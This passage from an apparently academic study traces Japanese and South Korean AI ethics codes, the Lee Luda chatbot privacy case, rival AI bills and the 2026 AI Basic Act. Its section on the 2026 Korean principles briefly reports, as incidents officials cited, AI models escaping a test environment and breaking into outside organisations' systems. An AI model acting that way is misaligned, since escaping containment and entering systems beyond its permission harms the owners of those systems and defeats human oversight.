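- solidarity, including consideration for future generations;
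- data management;
- accountability;
- safety;
- transparency.

The government was unusually open about its industrial aim. It wanted the standards to create conditions for self-regulation, so that they would not hold back AI research and industrial growth or unfairly burden companies seeking legitimate profits. The ministry described them as voluntary moral norms, not binding law, that respect companies' autonomy and encourage technical progress. Like the Japanese council, the Korean drafters made promoting AI part of ethics, by including in the third ethical principle a duty to promote AI that helps people live and prosper.

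The passages on safety are the weakest. The dignity principle requires AI to be safe and robust, but under the safety requirement developers need only try to prevent potential dangers and try to include a function that lets users control a system when it makes an obvious error or causes harm. A year earlier, the national AI strategy had raised the possibility of compulsory "kill switches" backed by criminal penalties. The drafters also explained that they were not assuming "strong AI", meaning a system that is aware of itself and can really think and act.

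The standards do not rank their principles. If privacy conflicts with transparency, for example, the people affected are supposed to discuss it and look for a compromise. This is reasonable for a general code, since the right balance may differ between a hospital and a bank. But a patient and a hospital don't negotiate as equals, and the standards give the patient no body to appeal to.

In November 2020, after a year of discussion among experts, the Consumers Union of Korea published a consumer bill of rights for the age of AI. Seven of its eight principles resemble the Korean government's, with headings such as fairness, transparency and accountability. The eighth, relief for damage, has no equivalent among the government's ten requirements.

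On 24 December, one day after presenting the standards, the government took up a plan for binding rules, so it did not regard voluntary ethics as a complete answer. The joint ministries' *Roadmap for AI Laws, Institutions and Regulation* (2020) contains 30 tasks and names harms more concretely than the ethics standards do. It cites the gender bias in Amazon's hiring system and a forecast that around seven million Korean jobs would change by 2030.

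### The codes compared

The table applies three of the tests from the beginning to the main published codes.

| Code | Timing | Legal force | Harms named or implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese AI society, 2017 | Three years after the row over the cover | None, with no checks on research | Loss of privacy, unfairness, poor security |
| MIC research guidelines, 2017 | Same year as Japan's first AI technology strategy | Expressly not for regulation | Loss of control, discrimination, opaque decisions |
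| South Korean charter, 2018 | More than a year after the 2016 master plan | Voluntary at first | Loss of control, lack of accountability, opacity |
| Social Principles, March 2019 | Three months before AI Strategy 2019 | Non-binding | Manipulation, discrimination, profiling, concentrated wealth |
| MIC guidelines on use, 2019 | Same year as AI Strategy 2019 | Voluntary measures | Bad data, unfairness, improper use |
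| South Korean standards, December 2020 | One year after the national AI strategy | Voluntary "moral norm" | Misuse, biased data, discrimination, physical and mental harm |

The shared slogan of a Fourth Industrial Revolution can't explain why Japan and South Korea worked in a different order. Japan's council finished its ethics principles before the strategy that adopted them, while South Korea published its strategy first and then spent a year on its ethics standards.

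The best evidence for marginalisation is that every code is soft law, and in several cases the drafters cited the burden on industry as a reason. But soft law was also normal in 2019. The European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, which the Japanese council compared closely with its own draft, were voluntary too. The East Asian codes compared less favourably only after the European Union proposed binding rules in April 2021.

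Officials in Japan and South Korea gave controllability less prominence while AI was becoming more capable. It was a separate principle in Japan in 2017 and in South Korea in 2018. By the end of 2020 neither country gave it its own heading, and all that remained was a clause about human intervention or a function for stopping obvious errors. International models may be the reason. The OECD entry *Human-Centered National Guidelines for AI Ethics* matches the Korean standards to four OECD principles, on human-centred values, transparency, safety and accountability, none of which has control in its title.

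The same OECD entry says the Korean standards aim to build a foundation for public discussion and to "secure social trust in artificial intelligence technology". It lists their estimated budget as "not applicable". A code can be written for very little money, but checking whether companies follow it costs more.

### Wright's charge of ethics-washing

Most of the Japanese codes grew out of the ELSI approach, which began with the Human Genome Project in the United States in 1990 and took hold in Japan after a UNESCO declaration in 1999. The approach guided the AI society's committee, a government advisory board on AI and society in 2016, and a health ministry report in 2017. That report called AI vital for an ageing population and mentioned ELSI briefly, as a way to promote AI while preventing possible harms. The ministry later funded a research group on the ethics of medical AI, which published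 several reports between 2019 and 2021.

Wright draws on Koichi Mikami, Ema and two colleagues, who argue that Japanese policy treats ELSI as a set of "problems" to solve so that society can benefit from technology. Ethicists then arrive after the engineers have made the main decisions. If a hospital buys software to decide which patients a doctor sees first, for example, an ELSI team might improve the explanation that patients receive, but it comes too late to ask whether the software should rank them by expected cost. In 2010 the European Commission moved towards "responsible research and innovation", which is meant to bring such questions into the research.

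ELSI has also done some good in Japan by giving Ema and other critics a recognised place on official committees and paying for research that companies had little reason to fund. The objection is to its position in the process, which a ministry could change without abandoning the approach.

Wright goes further and accuses the Japanese government of "ethics-washing" on a national scale. The term usually means adopting ethical principles to look responsible and put off regulation. Wright bases the charge on official documents from 2014 to 2023 and the three interviews, each about an hour long.

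Wright argues that the codes use universal language, define few of their terms and have no means of enforcement. He says their drafters took most of the content from American and European sources, including the engineers' association IEEE and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. He infers that officials cared less about the content than about being seen to lead, especially by a Japanese audience and ahead of China and South Korea. He also thinks that the utopian picture of Society 5.0 moves both the benefits and the dangers of AI into the future, so that nobody has to deal with discrimination today.

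His most concrete evidence is on gender. According to Ema, women made up 13.8% of the members who created the Social Principles, a document that describes a future society without gender barriers. On MIC's conference the share was about 5%. All nine programme managers of the government's flagship Moonshot research programme were Japanese men. Wright writes that the contrast "approaches a kind of gas lighting on a national scale".

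These figures show that the government didn't apply its principles to its own committees, although it had full power to do so, but they are not evidence that a balanced council would have written stronger rules. All three interviewees had helped write the codes, so they could describe the drafting but were poorly placed to judge the effects. Wright did not examine whether any company changed a product because of the principles, so it is hard to tell whether the policy had a weak effect or none.

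"Washing" also suggests pretence, but the Japanese drafters hid very little. They announced in capital letters that they were not preparing regulation. The interviewees gave two other reasons for vague wording: the disagreement about control and the need to satisfy foreign governments. Wright has good evidence of a gap between the promises and the means of keeping them, but weaker evidence about motives.

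### Promote first, regulate later

Legal scholars in South Korea judge their own government more mildly, saying that it promotes first and regulates later. They trace this habit from the robot charter to the ethics standards of 2020. They consider the content of those standards conventional and in line with earlier codes from around the world, but see the stated aim of protecting industry as distinctive. Their description of the government echoes the Korean legal principle of permitting new technology first, and it refers to an order of priorities without implying bad faith.

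Some evidence supports the Korean government's belief in self-regulation. The messaging company Kakao published an ethics charter for its algorithms in January 2018, and Samsung Electronics issued AI principles in 2019. Naver, which runs the country's most popular search engine, followed in February 2021. Several companies later added internal committees or checklists. In *Ministry of Science and ICT Announces National AI Ethical Standards* (2020), the law firm Shin & Kim advised businesses to pay attention to the draft official code because it set the direction for AI development across the country, even though compliance was voluntary.

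A company that regulates itself can still decide when its principles are too burdensome to follow. The milder verdict therefore depends on whether binding rules follow once officials understand the risks. If they do, promoting first is a defensible way to learn. Otherwise, someone whom an AI system has treated unfairly would struggle to tell the result from ethics-washing. The first test was the chatbot Lee Luda, which launched in the same month as the standards.

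### From national codes to the OECD and into law

All three of Wright's interviewees said that the MIC guidelines and the Social Principles had influenced the OECD's AI principles of May 2019, the first major set that governments agreed among themselves. Japanese delegates had presented their guidelines at the OECD, the G7 and the G20. In June 2019 the G20 endorsed principles modelled on the OECD's, and more than 50 governments, including those of the United States and China, have since agreed to them.

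South Korea had a more direct role in the OECD recommendation. It chaired the group of more than fifty experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society, and took an active part in negotiating the text. When South Korea's science ministry announced national standards in 2020, it cited the recommendation as one of its reasons.

Japan's participation in the OECD work is well documented, but it is harder to establish how much of the text came from Tokyo. The claim that Japan led comes mostly from the participants. The interviewees were judging their own work, and they also said they had built the Japanese principles by comparing and combining foreign ones. Similar wording can't show who influenced whom when everyone borrows from the same few sources.

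The OECD and G20 principles are voluntary as well, so taking part in them did not commit Japan or South Korea to stricter rules at home. Both governments also used international meetings to argue against early regulation. South Korea questioned whether it was right to put heavy duties on the industry for risks that some considered ill-defined. At the Council of Europe, Japan argued for non-binding principles, with rules for particular sectors where necessary, to avoid stifling innovation.

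The effect on domestic law is clearer in South Korea. The four principles of the voluntary 2018 charter went into the text of Article 62 of the framework act on intelligent informatization. Article 27 of the later AI Basic Act provides for national ethics principles, which the government adopted on 21 August 2026. The OECD entry *Social Principles of Human-centric AI* (2025) still lists Japan's 2019 principles as active and non-binding.

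South Korea's 2026 principles replace the 2020 standards and cover issues those standards left out. They keep human dignity and the common good as values and add a third, the sustainability of humanity. The introduction to the joint ministries' *Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Principles* (2026) lists over-dependence on AI, disinformation that threatens democratic decisions, fair payment for creative works used in training, and the burden on natural resources. The 2020 introduction gave only misuse and biased data as examples.

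The greatest change concerns frontier safety. The developers' forum PyTorchKR, in *"AI Ethics Principles" Released by the South Korean Government* (2026), describes the incidents officials cited as background. OpenAI models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic models had entered outside organisations' systems because a faulty set-up led them to treat real targets as simulated. In 2020 officials had set aside the idea of AI that could think and act for itself. Wright had treated talk of autonomous AI as a science-fiction theme that distracted from present harms, but by the summer of 2026 autonomous AI was causing some harm.

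Incidents abroad changed the list of dangers more than any new slogan did, which fits the weak-effect hypothesis. The justification changed less. In *Science Ministry Revises AI Ethics Principles After Six Years*, Choi Hyo-kyung (2026) quotes a ministry official who said that the public's worries had to be eased before the country could use AI well. This is the same reasoning of absorption as in the 2007 robot charter.

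Accountability was one of the ten requirements in 2020, but the six principles in the May 2026 draft revision, as Digital Today listed them, did not include it. The ministry restored it as a separate principle in response to the public consultation, which drew 116 written comments.

The new principles are still voluntary and do not replace the law, though ministries are supposed to base codes for particular fields on them. They come with 126 suggested tasks for suppliers, users, and government and society. In *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026), an industry official says that "these are things that we obviously need to do anyway". If that is true, the principles require little change from companies. According to *Government Releases Draft "AI Ethics Principles"* (Kim Mi-jung, 2026), companies at the public debate on the draft asked for practical guides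 and support. Civil society groups asked for the protection of basic rights and a redress procedure for people who suffer harm, much as the Consumers Union had in 2020.

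## Scandal, generative AI and safety summits, 2020 to 2024

The chatbot Lee Luda was released in South Korea in December 2020. Within weeks, users complained that it insulted minorities, and strangers' private messages appeared in its replies. Over the next four years, ChatGPT and a series of international summits added to the pressure on officials in Seoul and Tokyo. They had treated AI mainly as a source of growth, and now had to explain what they would do about its harms.

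### A chatbot made of private messages

The South Korean company Scatter Lab gave its chatbot Lee Luda the persona of a 20-year-old female student. More than 750,000 people talked to it on Facebook Messenger in less than a month, according to *South Korea*, the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis of the case.

The company built the chatbot from messages on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. It first trained a language model to judge which reply suited a conversation, using about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people. It then filled a database with about 100 million messages by women in their twenties. Unlike ChatGPT, which composes its sentences, Lee Luda replied to users by picking a message from this database, so they received sentences that real women had written to friends and partners.

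Scatter Lab had obtained the messages through two older apps, Text At and Science of Love, and it didn't remove or encrypt the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (2023) records that the chatbot exposed names, nicknames and home addresses. The other people in a user's conversations may never have used either app.

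The abusive replies caused as much anger as the leaks. Byoung-il Oh, president of the digital rights group Jinbonet, writes for APC, an international network of such groups, that critics said the chatbot produced hate speech against women, disabled people, sexual minorities and Black people. Scatter Lab suspended the service and later scrapped the model.

On 13 January 2021, three weeks after the government presented its ethics standards, civic groups asked the privacy regulator to investigate. According to Asia Economy, the groups argued that ethics should not depend on companies' goodwill and that society needed "realistic and clear legal norms" to control AI.

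### What the regulator could punish

The regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), had opened its investigation a day earlier. On 28 April 2021 it announced eight violations of the privacy law and charged Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, about $92,900. As reported by Jo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, this consisted of a fine of 55.5 million won and a penalty of 47.8 million. The commission found that the company had:

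- used the messages for a purpose that people had not agreed to;
- collected data from children under 14 without their guardians' consent;
- processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent;
- kept the data of people who had closed their accounts or had not used the apps for more than a year;
- posted AI models on the code-sharing site GitHub along with 1,431 messages that included 22 first names, 34 locations and details of relationships.

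Of the commission's findings, the one on consent mattered most to other companies. The terms of the two older apps mentioned "new service development", and Scatter Lab treated logging in as agreement. The commission decided that users could not have guessed from those words that a chatbot would repeat their messages.

The company's other possible defence was an exemption meant to help the AI industry, which came from the government's growth programme. In 2020 the National Assembly had amended the data laws, as the presidential committee had urged, to let companies use pseudonymised data (records with identifying details removed or replaced) for scientific research without asking for consent. The commission ruled that the exemption did not cover Scatter Lab, the first AI company it punished, because the company had not done enough to pseudonymise the messages and because sending whole sentences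 to the public was not scientific research. The decision was close, and the commission's chairman, Yoon Jong-in, said that "even the experts did not agree."

The fine came to about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each person whose messages the company had used. All eight violations concerned personal data, and the commission punished nobody for the chatbot's abusive output. The ethics standards called for respect for diversity but were voluntary. A company that made an equally abusive chatbot from lawfully obtained messages would have broken none of the rules the commission applied.

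South Korea's existing general privacy law provided a regulator and penalties for privacy violations, but only the new code of ethics covered discrimination by a chatbot. This fits the weak-effect hypothesis, since the enforceable part of the response came from older domestic law and not from the plans for a Fourth Industrial Revolution.

### After the fine

The government kept its existing approach. The privacy commission promised AI developers a self-assessment checklist and on-site advice. In May 2021 the government published a plan to implement the ethics standards through education, another checklist and a public forum. On 24 May, 120 civil society groups issued a declaration asking for much more: a national AI supervisor, mandatory risk assessment, transparency, and a way for people who are harmed to obtain redress.

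In early 2022, Scatter Lab published ethics principles and a policy on abusive conversations, and added software to detect abuse. It reported that 99.78% of the test version's output was free of toxic language. Lee Luda 2.0 followed in October 2022 and generated its own sentences, which removed the most direct way private messages had reached strangers. Absorption worked well here because the company needed people's trust to return to the market and made a safer chatbot to regain it.

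On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for a group of people whose messages Scatter Lab had used. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* reports that the court, like the regulator, rejected the company's arguments based on pseudonymisation and scientific research. It awarded the plaintiffs between 100,000 and 400,000 won each, hundreds of times what the fine had amounted to per person. The company appealed, according to Lee's *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (2025).

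The law has since become more favourable to companies. PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026) describes an amendment of 20 August 2026 that will let developers use lawfully collected personal data for AI beyond its original purpose. They may do so if pseudonymised or anonymised data would not be good enough, or if the project is in the public interest. The commission must review each use, and companies must disclose the practice in their privacy policies. Scatter Lab would still have been at fault for using the children's data, because it did not collect that data lawfully. But companies will be able to reuse messages for a new purpose, the central offence of 2021, if they get permission. The commission's chairperson defended the change by citing "an era when AI development leads to national competitiveness".

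A larger dispute over personal data arose from the government's own airport identification system, a task in the 2019 national AI strategy. Oh writes that the justice and science ministries gave a private company facial recognition data on 170 million Koreans and foreigners without their consent. The ministries called this an upgrade of the immigration system. The growth plan itself caused this controversy, rather than only neglecting a harm.

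### Rival bills

Members of the National Assembly had been proposing AI laws since the AlphaGo match of 2016. Most of the early bills were meant to promote the industry, and all of them lapsed in May 2020, when the Assembly's term ended. The National Human Rights Commission, a state body whose recommendations are not binding, had already objected to one of them. Asia Economy reported in 2020 that the commission saw a risk of discrimination and surveillance and wanted human rights protections in any law to promote AI. The case for regulation therefore predated Lee Luda, which brought it to a much larger audience.

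Two bills from 2021 show how divided opinion had become. Nearly three-quarters of the Act on Artificial Intelligence dealt with developing and using the technology. A later chapter covered trustworthiness, but developers only had to "endeavor" to achieve it, and the bill set no penalty for failing. The rival Act on Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence defined high-risk AI as systems with a significant effect on life, safety or basic rights. It would have imposed specific duties on companies that develop or operate them, given users rights, and set up a committee to deliberate on high-risk uses.

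Suppose a hospital's software wrongly sends a heart patient to the back of the queue. Under the first bill, the developer should have tried to make the software trustworthy but would face no consequences if it hadn't. Under the second, the patient could point to a duty that the developer or the hospital had broken.

The scandal helps explain why some legislators wanted to impose duties, but they took the category of high-risk AI from abroad. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in the same month as the Scatter Lab decision, and Korean legislators studied it closely. In *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, Park (2023) lists South Korea with Canada and Brazil as countries that modelled their bills on the European one.

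| Bill | Duties on companies | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Act on Artificial Intelligence, 2021 | To "endeavor" to make AI trustworthy | Mostly promotion, with no penalties on trustworthiness |
| Act on Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence, 2021 | Specific duties for high-risk AI | Rights for users and a deliberative committee |
| Fostering the AI industry and securing trust, 2022 | Notification only, for high-risk AI | "Permit first, regulate later" |
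| Merged bill, February 2023 | Requirements for high-risk AI | "Permit first, regulate later", a national AI plan and an AI committee |
| AI accountability, 2023 | Stricter and wider duties for high-risk AI | Civil penalties only |
| AI accountability and regulation, 2023 | Bans on some AI and more high-risk categories | Criminal penalties, but also "permit first, regulate later" |

The last bill in the table is the oddest, because its sponsors wanted to punish people for developing prohibited AI but also copied in the principle of "permit first, regulate later". A company could reasonably have been unsure which of the two applied to it.

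### The merged bill of 2023

On 14 February 2023 a subcommittee of the Assembly's science and technology committee merged the pending bills and passed the result. *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of what followed. The account is partisan, because Jinbonet helped to produce it and had campaigned against the bill, but it draws on the subcommittee's minutes and on letters from the science ministry. Chang and colleagues say the members hardly debated the main issues. BSA (2023), a software industry group, had sent the committee its comments on the 2022 bill only the day before, which supports the charge of haste.

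The merged bill let companies develop AI without prior government approval. Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Act Fostering the AI Industry and Establishing a Foundation* records that it also provided for ethical principles and placed requirements on high-risk systems. Almost everyone outside the government disliked some part of the bill.

Industry objected to the high-risk requirements. Oh writes that companies, sympathetic experts and conservative newspapers argued that Europe was regulating AI because it had fallen behind, and that South Korea had an industry to lose. Naver and Kakao were building their own large models. A more careful version of the argument is that legislators had little evidence of which systems do harm when sorting them into risk categories, so they might burden safe products and miss dangerous ones.

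Civil society groups objected to "permit first, regulate later". Oh says the bill included no obligations to control risks, no penalties, and no remedies for people harmed. The first claim goes too far, because the bill did contain requirements for high-risk AI. The objections about penalties and remedies are more serious. If companies could ignore the requirements without penalty, industry had less to fear from the bill than it said.

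On 21 August 2023, the National Human Rights Commission joined the critics of "permit first, regulate later", advising the Speaker of the Assembly to delete it and add measures against discrimination and human rights violations. These included human rights impact assessments, which identify, before a system goes into use, whose rights it might infringe and how to prevent that. The commission had issued its own AI guidelines in May 2022. Cho reports in *Human Rights Commission Establishes AI Human Rights Guidelines... Recommends Government Compliance* that it asked the prime minister and the relevant ministries to carry them out.

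Chang and colleagues write that the Assembly completely ignored this opinion, but the science ministry, which in practice controlled the text, later removed the clause. The ministry made few other concessions, and in closed meetings it told companies that it had "minimally incorporated civil society's opposing views". Removing the clause also changed less than it seemed to, because the same principle stayed in the general law on administrative regulation, where it covers all new technology.

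The bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. The April election had left legislators little time for it. Members of the next Assembly proposed about 20 new AI bills within six months, and the governing party's version omitted "permit first, regulate later" from the start.

### A choice between growth and safety

Jongheon Kim's earlier work had linked the Fourth Industrial Revolution in South Korea to fears of being colonised again. In *Defining risk in AI legislation* (2024), Kim argues that the trouble with these bills comes from the country's developmental approach to information technology, which puts competitiveness ahead of possible harm to society. People who think this way see promotion and regulation as a binary choice, in which any protection from unpredictable technology makes it harder to keep up with rival countries. Kim wants slower, more inclusive discussion that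 covers a wider range of risks.

The claim that Europe regulates because it is losing is a clear example, since it implies that a safety rule is a sign of weakness. The ministry is another example, since it treated each concession to civil society as a burden on companies and made few of them.

The idea of a binary choice only partly explains the texts of the bills. From 2022 onwards, most sponsors tried to include both promotion and regulation, and the resulting bills were more often incoherent than clearly in favour of growth. If legislators assumed that the two aims conflict, they would be likely to bargain over the number of clauses for each and less likely to ask which rules might help both. Such rules exist. Clearer limits on the use of private messages in 2020, for example, could have saved Scatter Lab's first product.

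South Korea's three years of failed bills might simply reflect ordinary disagreement and an election calendar. Legislators everywhere find AI hard to regulate, and the European Union needed more than two and a half years to agree on its act. Kim's argument explains what the bills contained better than it explains why they took so long.

### Japan after ChatGPT

Japan had no scandal comparable to Lee Luda. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of 2022, put AI's harms on the country's political agenda. On 9 May 2023, a project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party gave Prime Minister Fumio Kishida a white paper whose title, *Japan's National Strategy in the New Era of AI*, still presented AI as a matter of national strategy. The government set up an AI Strategic Council the same month, and on 26 May the council published a summary of the issues. Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological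 Domains*, points out that the summary dealt mainly with the risks of generative AI, unlike any earlier Japanese strategy. For the time being, the council still relied on businesses to address these risks voluntarily.

Japanese industry fitted generative AI into the existing Society 5.0 vision. In June 2023 Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, published *Using AI to Realize Society 5.0 for SDGs*, which called for more use of AI, "guardrails" against its risks, and Japanese models to reduce dependence on foreign ones. The risks it discussed were pupils who stop thinking for themselves, copyright infringement, biased training data and leaks of personal information. It did not mention loss of control over AI or AI help with weapons. Keidanren still considered its 2019 AI principles "universally applicable".

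Society 5.0 was Japan's official vision both in 2022, when the government's AI strategy contained little about risk, and in 2023, when its advisers wrote mostly about risk. The government kept the slogan even after the release of ChatGPT changed its agenda, as expected under the weak-effect hypothesis.

### The Hiroshima process and the business guidelines

Japan chaired the G7 in 2023. At the Hiroshima summit in May, G7 leaders told their ministers to begin talks on generative AI, which became the Hiroshima AI Process. In December the G7 adopted a framework with guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (Yoshinaga, 2025) calls it the first international framework to combine the two. It is voluntary and leaves each country free to regulate in its own way. In May 2024 Japan launched a wider group of supporting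 countries, which had 58 members by October 2025.

The process placed little burden on Japanese companies. Keidanren admitted that Japan lagged "far behind internationally" in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other products are built, so a code for developers of these models mainly concerned foreign companies. This may be one reason why Japan's government could champion rules for advanced AI abroad while its industry hardly objected. South Korea was in a different position because Naver and Kakao were developing foundation models.

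At home, the communications ministry and the economy ministry published the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024. They replaced the communications ministry's separate guidelines on research and on use, and the economy ministry's on governance. This gave companies a single code in place of the overlapping ones that the contest between the ministries had produced. The new code followed the Hiroshima code and drew on European, American and British sources and on advice from the World Economic Forum. The ministries put agile governance into practice by revising the guidelines in November 2024 and again in March 2025.

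The preface gives three reasons for avoiding binding rules: Japan needs AI because its workforce is shrinking, laws take too long to keep up with the technology, and detailed rules could stifle innovation. The first and third concern economic growth, and the first comes directly from Society 5.0. But an ageing population could also be a reason for binding rules, since a society about to depend on machines for nursing and transport may need enforceable safety duties more than others do.

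Yoshinaga argues that soft law works in Japan because companies follow guidelines anyway. They fear for their reputations, want to keep the government's support, and know that stricter rules may follow if they misbehave. Many of them also sit on the commissions that write the guidelines. Ichikawa agrees that most businesses comply, but notes that guidelines often don't reach small companies and that people with bad intentions ignore them. The second gap is more worrying for frontier safety, because someone who wants help with a weapon won't follow a code for businesses.

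By then some of Japan's politicians had begun to doubt that guidelines were enough. In February 2024 the ruling party's project team outlined a bill that would have required developers of advanced AI to notify the government and report to it. Ichikawa thinks the main motive was to avoid criticism from abroad if advanced AI caused trouble and Japan had no law. Japan later passed a much softer law.

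### Bletchley, Seoul and the safety institutes

Governments quickly took up frontier safety. Park traces the basic concept to a March 2023 statement by the AI company Anthropic, and Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had adopted the concept by July. In November the British government made frontier safety the theme of the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries including South Korea issued a joint declaration. Britain also opened the world's first AI safety institute that month to test advanced systems, carry out basic safety research, and exchange information with other countries.

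South Korea co-hosted the next meeting in May 2024. Its organisers called it the AI Seoul Summit, without the word "Safety", and the participating leaders paired safety with two other goals, innovation and inclusivity. The pairing can be read as absorbing safety into an agenda of innovation, which Korean officials had always put first. It also helped diplomatically, because countries without a leading AI company have little reason to attend a meeting about the dangers of other people's models and more reason to attend one about sharing the benefits. The participants also reaffirmed the Bletchley Declaration, so the wider agenda did not replace the earlier one.

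The summit had some effect on Korean politics. The science ministry cited it when pressing the Assembly, unsuccessfully, to pass the merged bill. Later in 2024 the governing party's new bill imposed a duty on developers of generative AI trained with more than a set amount of computing power. According to Legal 500's *South Korea*, they would have to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and monitor and respond to safety incidents. Legislators had been proposing duties for high-risk AI since 2021, so a Tech Policy Press commentary, *South Korea May Regret Being First With New AI Law*, is unfair to them in claiming that the country caught the "AI safety bug" by hosting the summit. The claim is more plausible for the computing threshold, although the European Union and the United States had begun to regulate advanced models a few months before the summit.

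Japan announced an AI safety institute in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit, and opened it in February 2024 at the Information-technology Promotion Agency in Tokyo. The institute develops methods and standards for evaluating AI and publishes practical guidance. South Korea's institute followed in November 2024 to study safety risks and cooperate with other institutes, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

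When Japan's and South Korea's institutes opened, they could test a model if its developer cooperated, but no AI law let them demand access or stop its release. Japan had no general AI law in 2024, and South Korea's Assembly passed one a month after its institute opened. That law gave the powers to investigate and order corrections to the science ministry, which also promotes the industry.

### Who had left the gap

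The growth plans mostly do not explain the lack of safety institutes. No government had one before November 2023, whatever slogan it used, and Japan opened its institute within about three months of the first. If Japan's industrial framing had caused it to overlook severe risks, it would probably not have been among the earliest.

By Ichikawa's count, however, 2.5% of the sentences in Japan's AI Strategy 2022 concerned governance, against 24% in Britain's national AI strategy, 26% on the American government's AI website and 65% in a European Commission white paper. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the European document was largely a proposal for regulation and Japan had put its ethics into separate documents, such as the Social Principles. But the British text was a national strategy like Japan's and gave almost ten times as large a share to governance. Britain then led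 on frontier safety. The counts can't prove that Britain's attention to governance caused that lead, but they do suggest that Japan followed an agenda set elsewhere.

Ichikawa attributes the low figure to culture, arguing that Western countries with a Christian tradition fear machines that rival humans, while the Japanese, with a Shinto and Buddhist background and friendly robots in their comics, do not. This theory is hard to reconcile with South Korea, where Christianity is widespread and the government also preferred voluntary rules. It also doesn't fit the views of the communications ministry's advisers, some of whom had doubted as early as 2017 that people could control future AI. Ichikawa more usefully observes that Japanese strategies begin their discussions of AI risk with the country's international contribution, which suggests that officials saw frontier safety primarily as diplomacy.

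The growth plans were more responsible for what governments did with ideas they already had. Japan had dropped controllability as a separate principle by 2019, and Yoshinaga now suggests reviving it as systems become more autonomous. In South Korea, the 2019 strategy's draft plans for "kill switches" led to a legal power. Article 60 of the framework act on intelligent informatization allows the science minister to set minimum safety measures for AI, including ways to shut a system down from outside in an emergency. The ministry did not need a summit to use this power, but as far as Chang and colleagues could tell in February 2025, it had still not issued the measures.

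## South Korea's AI Basic Act, 2024 to 2026

The National Assembly passed South Korea's first general AI law on 26 December 2024, seven months after the merged bill lapsed and twelve days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol. The Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, usually called the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. According to Digital Today, it governs AI wherever no other law has special provisions.

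Legislators put the promotion of AI and protection from its harms into the same law. The purpose clause, in CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), begins with human rights and dignity and ends with "strengthening national competitiveness". ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a critique from an industry-friendly American think tank, calls South Korea the first country to combine a national strategy, an industrial policy and AI regulation in one statute. Korean growth plans had used humane language since 2017, so the order of words in the purpose clause proves little about the Act's priorities, and its duties and penalties are better evidence of them.

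### Eighteen articles to nine

The English text from KLRI now has 46 articles, including three that legislators inserted after 2024.

| Purpose | Articles | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting the industry | 13 to 26, with the three insertions, and 37 | 18 |
| Duties on companies | 31 to 36 | 6 |
| Investigations, penalties and fines | 40, 42 and 43 | 3 |
| Voluntary ethics, certification and trust | 27 to 30 | 4 |
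| Aims, plans, institutions and procedure | 1 to 12, 38, 39 and 41 | 15 |

On this count, eighteen articles promote AI and nine restrain it. All three insertions promote AI. The count is crude, since an article that lets a minister suspend a product may matter more than several on start-ups, and Article 13 supports the safe use of AI as well as its development. But restraint makes up a much larger share of the Act than of the 2019 national strategy, where only four of the 100 tasks concerned ethics and "dysfunction".

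The labour scholar Yang Seung-yeop reaches a similar conclusion by contrasting a European model of AI law, which stresses basic rights, with an American one centred on industry. Yang finds that the Korean Act mixes the two, with somewhat more weight on industry.

The Act has no article devoted to "permit first, regulate later", the principle that the National Human Rights Commission had opposed in the merged bill, but it keeps much of the principle's substance. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* notes that the Act bans no uses of AI, unlike the European Union's law. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*, the providers of most AI systems have no duties under it. Companies decide whether their own systems belong to a regulated category. The general law on administrative regulation also still contains the "permit first" principle for all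 new technology.

### High-impact AI

The most important regulated category is high-impact AI. A system belongs to it if it could significantly affect human life, safety or basic rights and if someone uses it in one of these areas:

- energy supply;
- drinking water;
- health care;
- medical devices;
- nuclear materials and facilities;
- biometric data in criminal investigations;
- decisions that strongly affect a person's rights, such as hiring and loans;
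- transport;
- government decisions that affect the public;
- the assessment of pupils.

The government can add areas to the list by decree. The list includes hiring and loans, so it covers ethics as well as product safety, a change from the 2019 sandbox rules.

A company must check before launch whether its system is high-impact, and it can ask the science ministry to confirm. If the system qualifies, the company must tell users in advance that it uses AI. It must also plan for risks, protect users, have people supervise the system and keep records. Companies need only make an effort to assess the system's effects on basic rights. One of the 2021 bills had used similar wording. Companies still have some commercial reason to do the assessment, because public bodies must prefer systems that have gone through one.

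People affected by AI can ask for a clear explanation of the main principles behind a result, as far as this is technically and reasonably feasible. Industry groups told AJP that the right is largely symbolic because only a few companies can interpret how a complex system produces its results. That may be true of the largest language models, but lenders can often say which facts about an applicant lowered a score. The feasibility limit also creates a bad incentive, since operators have to explain less when their systems are harder to interpret.

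How much the high-impact category covers depends on how the government interprets it. In January 2026 officials told AJP that the only systems then meeting the threshold were vehicles at Level 4 or above, which drive themselves without a person ready to take over. On that reading, the other nine areas contained no high-impact systems when the Act took effect, although South Korean companies were already using AI in hiring and lending. A March 2025 report for the free-market Center for Free Enterprise had found that businesses welcomed legal certainty and state support but worried that officials would apply a vague definition too widely.

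### Labels and the computing threshold

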